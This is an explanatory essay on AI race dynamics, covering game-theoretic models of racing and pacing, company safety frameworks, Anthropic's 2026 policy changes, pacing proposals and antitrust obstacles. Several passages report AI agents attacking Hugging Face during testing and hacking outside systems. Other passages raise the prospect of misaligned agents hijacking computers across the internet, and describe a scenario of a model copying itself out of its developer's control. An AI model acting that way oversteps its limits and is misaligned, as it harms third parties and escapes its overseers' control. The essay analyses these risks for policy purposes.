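In the experiments with a known danger point, players who fell short of 150 chips were penalized automatically, but nothing happens automatically to a company that ignores an agreed tripwire, even a clear and undisputed one. The students with an uncertain danger point were free to agree on an artificial one. They proposed 166 chips on average but contributed 77. Companies in an assurance game can use an agreed tripwire to decide when to stop, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to make ignoring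 it expensive, for example by holding a bond that violators forfeit. The Carnegie Endowment primer likewise predicts that voluntary promises will not be enough without regulation and probably international coordination.

States could also make conditional promises to one another, as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests. One critic replied that the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The objection has some force, because a treaty that requires nothing until the warning sign appears lets every country develop AI at full speed until then. Setting the trigger well before the danger point would help, but countries that doubt the danger would then have less reason to join.

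Companies that commit to stopping if a warning sign appears, but fear stopping alone, can add an escape clause. It lets them drop the commitment if a developer that has not made the same commitment is close to building a more capable model. This protects careful companies from falling behind a reckless one, but a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could release them from their promises just when the warning sign appears.

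## When competing companies race and when they slow down

An AI company that caused a global catastrophe would suffer from it too, which gives it a reason to be careful. In researchers' models of AI races, whether that reason is enough depends heavily on companies' ability to see what their rivals are doing and respond in time.

### Why fear of disaster is not enough

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three, and a company that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. How much would a month's wait by all three have to reduce the total hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe) for them to choose to wait?

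- Under one rule for all three, 0.25 percentage points is enough. That covers the cost of earning their money a month later.
- A company acting alone removes only a third of the danger but bears the full cost of its own delay, so the figure rises to 0.75 points.
- The company also becomes less likely to win the prize, which raises the figure to about 8.3 points.

The companies therefore race, putting half of their computing power into making models more capable. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would extend that time to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company adopted the slow pace, the other two would slow down somewhat, but the chance would still be 57%.

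These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and made the prize contest strong enough that companies would choose to race at the assumed speed. If the chance starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. In that case, the prize also explains less of the gap, and the companies' habit of counting only their own share of the danger explains more.

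In Gan's model, companies respond to a requirement for more safety work by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Raising the share of computing that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse disaster may not deter companies from racing either. The paper studies a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, when the winner takes nearly everything. If the first AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster whichever company deploys it, a company faces the same risk whether it goes first or second, so only the prize affects its choice.

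This holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If one company's restraint could lead the other to hold back too, waiting might prevent the disaster, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts the result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race begins and can sustain cooperation if the expected harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first.

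### A race in which teams choose their safety once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, which they published in a journal in 2016. It has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
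- *e* is hostility between teams, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* (skill minus safety) wins, so a team can go faster by cutting safety. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting safety.

In an example with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Both start with safety of 0.9, and one considers lowering it to 0.89. Its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%, and winning is worth 0.9 more than losing, so it would gain about 0.009. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be one percentage point less likely to work, which would reduce its expected payoff by 0.005. So it lowers its safety, and the other team has the same reason to do the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and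 the loss are equal.

Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time.

With more teams or other values, safety settles at μ / (*e* × *n*), or at 1 if that is larger than 1. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together they give these chances of disaster:

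| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner between two. When hostility (*e*) is 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) is 4, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

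Surprisingly, information increases the danger. In the top row, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose safety of 0.5. A team that knows only its own capability chooses safety of half that capability, so only the strongest possible team is as careful as the teams that know nothing. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.2 means safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

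Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing hostility through joint projects and shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge. Deterrence is impossible in their model, though, because each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what another team has done.

### What makes restraint easier

The five conditions that favour cooperation, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, concern only a company's payoffs and its trust in its rival. Call the payoffs *a* if both slow down, *b* for slowing alone, *c* for racing alone and *d* if both race. In an assurance game, a company should slow down if the probability that its rival will do the same is above

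(*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

With payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1, this is one half. It falls to one third if *a* rises to 4 or *c* falls to 1, and a change of only half a point in *b* (upwards) or *d* (downwards) has the same effect. Recent events illustrate all five conditions:

- **High trust.** At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. Such statements cost little to make, so they probably raise trust only slightly.
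- **Shared upside.** In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If common standards made customers more willing to trust AI with important work, all of the companies would gain.
- **Low exposure.** Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview when the model was several months ahead of the trend in hacking. Holding back was probably less risky for Anthropic than it would have been for a company without a lead.
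- **Low advantage.** Customers who can easily switch to a later model make it less valuable to arrive first. When Gan halves the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, the companies cut capability research from 50% of their computing to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.
- **Shared downside.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of OpenAI's own models. If companies expect more incidents like this when everyone hurries, a race looks less attractive to all of them.

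Real companies interact over many rounds, which generally makes cooperation easier. A company that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds, and one that keeps its word can build a reputation for doing so. The 2019 paper therefore considers single-round examples like this one too pessimistic. Such examples would be more realistic if one company could suddenly gain a permanent lead, because it would then have little reason to care about later rounds.

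Industries have also policed themselves, with mixed results. The paper compares a programme in the American chemical industry with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose serious penalties.

### Two companies that can change speed at any time

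*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously respond to each other. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the most capable model is at or below the threshold. Once that model is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

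A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β (beta). If both go at full speed, each company's profits grow at α − β.

The paper compares two strategies. A company that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the company stands:

- If it is behind, it races to catch up.
- If it is ahead, it may race a little further, but it then normally waits for its rival or the safety threshold to catch up.
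- If the two are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety does.
- If they are level and slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety has caught up.

Suppose that *g* is 0.5, α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, and that the companies discount future profits at 15% a year. If they start level at the threshold and pace, profits grow at 5% a year without danger, and the total discounted profit is 1 / (0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times this year's profit. If they race, profits grow at 10% a year, but a constant 8% yearly hazard of disaster reduces the total to 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + 0.08), or about 7.7 times this year's profit.

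Racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 5% a year here. Both companies prefer pacing when the hazard is larger than that. (If the hazard rises as models move further above the threshold, the paper uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

There is also an upper limit, (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% in this example. The two limits create three regions:

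| Effective yearly hazard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not |
| 5% to 10% | Both are stable |
| Above 10% | Pacing is stable, and racing is not |

### Why they may race when both prefer to pace

At 8%, the companies are in the middle region. To see what holds pacing together there, suppose first that each company had to choose one speed forever. The paper's profit formula then gives these values, in multiples of this year's profit and with company A's first:

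| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 4.3, 12.5 |
| **A races** | 12.5, 4.3 | 7.7, 7.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing becomes stable only because the companies can respond to each other. If A speeds up and B immediately does the same, A gets 7.7 instead of 12.5, which is less than the 10 it gave up by speeding up.

But A can't get the 10 by slowing down alone. If B always races, B's model will be the most capable one, and the danger will be the same however slowly A goes. A company that is already ahead does gain a short period of safety by slowing down, until its rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, that safety isn't worth the lost lead, because slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing on is worth 0.3448. Each company races because it expects the other to, even though each would prefer that both slow down. Above the upper limit,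 the short period of safety is worth more than the lead, so the leader would slow down even if its rival raced.

The companies also have to start pausing early enough. With the same numbers, a joint pause at 8% hazard is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, even two evenly matched companies that are willing to cooperate will prefer to race.

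Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 2% and 4%, so at 8% only pacing is stable. Gan finds instead that companies respond to more safety work by racing faster. The results differ because safety work in Gan's model only makes a race less dangerous, while here it also lets companies that pace grow almost as fast as those that race.

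In *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists examine what happens when a company isn't sure that its rival is rational. In this version, a company that stops can never restart, and its rival might be a type that never stops. In the case they study, two rational companies would each prefer to stop at once if the other did. When trust is low, the companies race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

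### What hidden models do to pacing

AI companies usually have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by hiding each company's progress for a fixed time before release. A company can then race in secret while its rival is still going slowly, and by the time the rival notices, it can't catch up. The longer progress stays hidden, the more tempting it is to race in secret.

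In the example, the paper's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Yearly hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |

Above 10%, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore does most damage when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

The eight-year figure comes from an example in which profits change slowly. If the rates for profits, discounting and danger were all ten times as high, the same calculation would give about ten months. That may be closer to the AI industry, where a few months' lead can matter a great deal.

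A company could shorten the delay by letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an independent examiner such as METR that works inside the company with access like an employee's. A company might accept this out of self-interest, since a rival that can see it going slowly has less reason to race.

The model probably understates the case for such access. It assumes that an AI system creates no danger until its release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

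### When information about rivals helps

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increases the danger, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it makes restraint possible. The results are compatible because the models differ in what competitors learn and when. In the earlier model, teams learn how capable their rivals are just before making a single choice, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety they can keep and still compete. In the later model, companies learn what their rivals are doing while there is still time to respond, which makes cheating less profitable.

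In practice, an evaluator who publishes a company's latest internal test scores may show both that the company is keeping to the agreed pace and how close its rivals are. Reporting only whether a company has stayed within an agreed limit may be safer. Complete secrecy is not a good alternative, since Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that it can make trust harder to build.

Faster detection can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that expects to learn quickly when its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that news before it stops. If both companies wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, improving monitoring can first destroy an agreement to stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough.

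Gan considers a much more radical kind of openness, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger they all face equally, so they slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

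### More companies and different beliefs

Real AI races involve more than two companies, which probably makes restraint harder. In Gan's model, two companies put 11% of their computing into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds total industry resources fixed and finds that dividing them among more companies shifts them from safety to speed. It also finds that in a large enough market, companies race for AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value.

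Some results for two companies also hold for more. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for why companies eventually stop works for any number, if each company can see the others stop and trusts them to be rational. With five companies, though, it is more likely that at least one will be secretive or reckless. Mergers would reduce that problem but concentrate power, and Saeri and colleagues' expert panel ranked centralised power among the most likely sources of catastrophe.

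The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone. Some accidents mostly hurt the company that causes them, which makes caution more attractive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had players race with this kind of private risk, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game of the same type to more than two companies. A company moves 1.5 steps when it develops unsafely and one step when it develops safely. Each unsafe choice adds to its risk of a setback, but it faces that risk only if it wins or ties for first. A company facing this private risk can't ignore the danger on the grounds that its rival would have caused it anyway, so Tan's cancellation doesn't apply.

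Other disasters would mostly harm people outside the industry, so a company that cares only about its profits would be less careful than the models predict. Company leaders may also care about other people, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing becomes easier to sustain if companies take any of society's losses into account.

Disagreement about the risk may be a more serious problem. In the pacing model, both companies know the hazard. Suppose instead that A believes it is 8% and B believes it is 4%. B then expects 11.1 from racing and 10 from pacing, so it races. A would still prefer that both paced, but against a racing rival it expects 7.7 from racing and 4.3 from pacing, so it races too. Shared tests could therefore slow the race, even without new promises or penalties, if they convinced B, the less worried company, that the danger was greater than it thought.

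### Whether customers would reward safety

These models mostly leave out customers who prefer safer products. If buyers could tell which AI models were safe, they would pay more for them, and a careful company could gain business instead of losing it. In the pacing example, suppose that customers' reluctance to buy risky models cut the profit from a company's own progress from α = 0.20 to 0.15. The upper limit would fall from 10% to 7.5%, so at 8% hazard racing would no longer be stable. (This is a crude calculation, because it also lowers the reward for safe progress.)

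Being first may also be worth less than AI companies think. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* cites research suggesting that companies entering a market later often do better, because they can copy the leader's work and learn what customers want. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

However, customers have trouble judging how safe an AI model is. Passengers can't inspect an aeroplane's software either, but regulators do it for them. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way for customers to learn when those accidents might be catastrophic. Even developers may overestimate the safety of their own models.

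Customers also have little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits other people. A business will presumably pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, because it would notice the damage. It gains much less from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to develop a biological weapon. Safety is therefore most likely to become a competitive advantage where failures are frequent, visible and harmful to the buyer, and the largest risks don't fit that description.

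Microsoft faced this problem with facial recognition in 2018. A company that built in safeguards against misuse would have to pay for them, while the people they protected were often not its customers. Microsoft asked governments to require these safeguards of every company, so that careful developers would not bear the cost alone.

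## What AI companies have promised each other and the public

Microsoft asked for legislation, but the developers of frontier models began with voluntary promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would tighten its safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

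The most demanding promise in Anthropic's original policy was to pause developing and deploying models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to do this if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all left themselves room to do less on safety if a competitor was less careful. Mengesha notes that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind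 wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Mengesha approves of Anthropic's clause being public and conditional, but objects that it only loosens commitments. In theory, the clause could also deter developers from dropping their safeguards to get ahead, because they would gain little if everyone else then did the same. A similar threat keeps the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model at a slow pace. But the clause can deter only if companies can see one another's safeguards, which they mostly can't.

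### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the second alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

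- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
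- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

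The argument is coherent, but the original promise to pause was meant to stop a company that can't build the necessary safeguards. Ambiguous tests are also a reason to set the threshold lower, and Anthropic had been adding safeguards whenever it was unsure. The change is therefore easiest to defend if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, which is a convenient one for Anthropic to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

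In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, which it grades itself on, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The gap between its two sets of measures is widest for models that could automate AI research:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
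| Theft of the model | Ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even with top states among the thieves |
| Misuse by insiders | Central logs of critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | A strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, gets significant help in causing a catastrophe |
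| Harmful goals in the model | Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and internal workings | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. METR's October estimate for the company was 1.9 times, with a margin of error that extended well past double, so even a careful outside measurement left it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

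The new policy still has a section on competitors, but it reverses the old default. Anthropic used to keep its safeguards unless a rival went ahead without them. Now it commits to the stricter recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. The two rules give the same result when developers can see what their rivals are doing, but when they can't, the old rule kept the safeguards in place and the new one does not.

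### The employees' statement

By the summer, people at several companies were asking for outside help. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

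The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society might need more time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

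An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories and a later one 1,386. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that the Hugging Face attack had forced it to pause its own training.

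The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause. Such a modest request probably explains why so many senior people could sign, and it also makes the signatures weak evidence of what any of them would give up.

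The statement may still have been useful, because in an assurance game each player needs to know that the others would prefer to cooperate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave roughly that reason for signing. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

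### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he thought a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

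He says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

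His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company admits a team from an organisation such as METR to check whether it keeps its promises.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

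When the essay was published, Anthropic had committed itself only to the first step, which lets others see how fast a company is going but doesn't slow it down.

Two rivals, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the call within two days. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement, but said other forces were still pushing for speed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Companies in an assurance game would say these things, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma might too, since each would like the others to slow down.

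### What they have done since

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term President Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems
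- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

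Anthropic has since taken the most specific steps. Amodei (2026) confirms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

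Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial compared with those gaps but small compared with the acceleration in progress. If Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, a year brings as much progress as about 99 weeks at the old pace. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, the year would still have brought about 87 weeks' worth of progress. The actual delay affected only one stage of one model. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) drew attention to the same contrast in early November.

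OpenAI's clearest step was Altman's statement that it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Google, Meta and xAI joined the accord, but in November Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu still cited self-improving AI as a reason for the company's recent gains.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Even if the heads of the leading AI companies all want to slow down, agreeing with each other to do so could be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A joint decision to delay the release of better models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

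A good motive may not help much to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because competitors can't defend an agreement that restricts competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

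The companies also face private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover triple damages. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers.

Antitrust law does leave AI companies several options. A company may slow down alone, say so publicly and hope that others follow. Competitors may lobby the government together, and they can often share safety research or write technical standards. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

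An agreement on how fast to develop AI is the hard case. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether to treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

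Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle than the companies' request implies. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires no agreement, because each company only has to watch its rival and respond. A government could also set the limit itself, and companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. But before slowing down, a company may want to know that its rivals will too, and it has good reason to be nervous about asking them.

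#### No shared plan for an emergency

Companies also lack a joint plan for when prevention fails, a problem Mengesha calls the coordination gap. Each framework has internal triggers for particular hazards, but the companies have no shared vocabulary for failures that cross several fields and no agreed procedure for raising the alarm, and they don't know what the others would do once a trigger fired. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The people responding might be discussing such a case with one another for the first time.

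Something like this happened in July, when Hugging Face had to contain the break-in and report it to the police before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test them in drills. It could reward good plans with access to public computing or government contracts. Other industries already have parts of this, such as the international scale for classifying nuclear incidents, which lets people in different countries understand at once how serious an event is.

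The registry would need much less trust than an agreement to slow down, and companies could file their plans with the authority rather than show them to competitors. Mengesha acknowledges that a company can file an impressive plan that it has no ability or intention to carry out.

#### What investors expect

Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's shares began trading in November. OpenAI postponed its own public offering but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

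A rough calculation shows that a short delay costs a company's investors far more if rivals use it to take some of the company's profits permanently. Suppose a company is worth $1.4 trillion because of its future profits, which investors discount at 10% a year. If every profit arrives six weeks late, the company loses about 1.2% of its value, or $16 billion. If the delay also lets rivals permanently take a tenth of its profits, it loses nearly $140 billion more. A joint slowdown would avoid most of the larger loss but not the smaller one, which grows with the length of the delay. A year's wait would cost about $130 billion even if every rival waited too.

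### Critics and their targets

Some critics think the companies want rules to protect themselves from competition, which economists call regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner made this charge in the title of an article, *Anthropic Armageddon: Dario Amodei's doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but it also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

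Critics can cite Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since a cartel would want the same thing. The companies can reply that their proposals mainly burden themselves. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and embedded evaluators mainly inconvenience the companies that have to admit them. Pacing also need not protect the leader, since in Fudenberg and Koh's version the company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up.

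The charge of self-interest fits some proposals much better than others. A broad antitrust exemption would let the largest companies decide among themselves how fast to compete, without input from customers or newcomers. If a public body set the limits and outsiders checked compliance, the companies would have much less opportunity for abuse. Companies that warn about AI may be right even if their motives are selfish, but those motives are a good reason not to let them write the rules.

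Other critics ask why companies want the state to stop work that they could stop themselves. The companies answer that if one of them paused alone, a less careful developer would take the lead. The race models partly support this, since a leader that slows down alone may gain only a short period of safety. But the argument applies only to a full stop. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can take a smaller step alone and survive, and nothing in antitrust law prevents its rivals from doing the same.

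Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the strategy behind the answer. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also admits that leading the race speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes, and that even the best current practice is badly inadequate. Amodei defends the strategy by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for safety.

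On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

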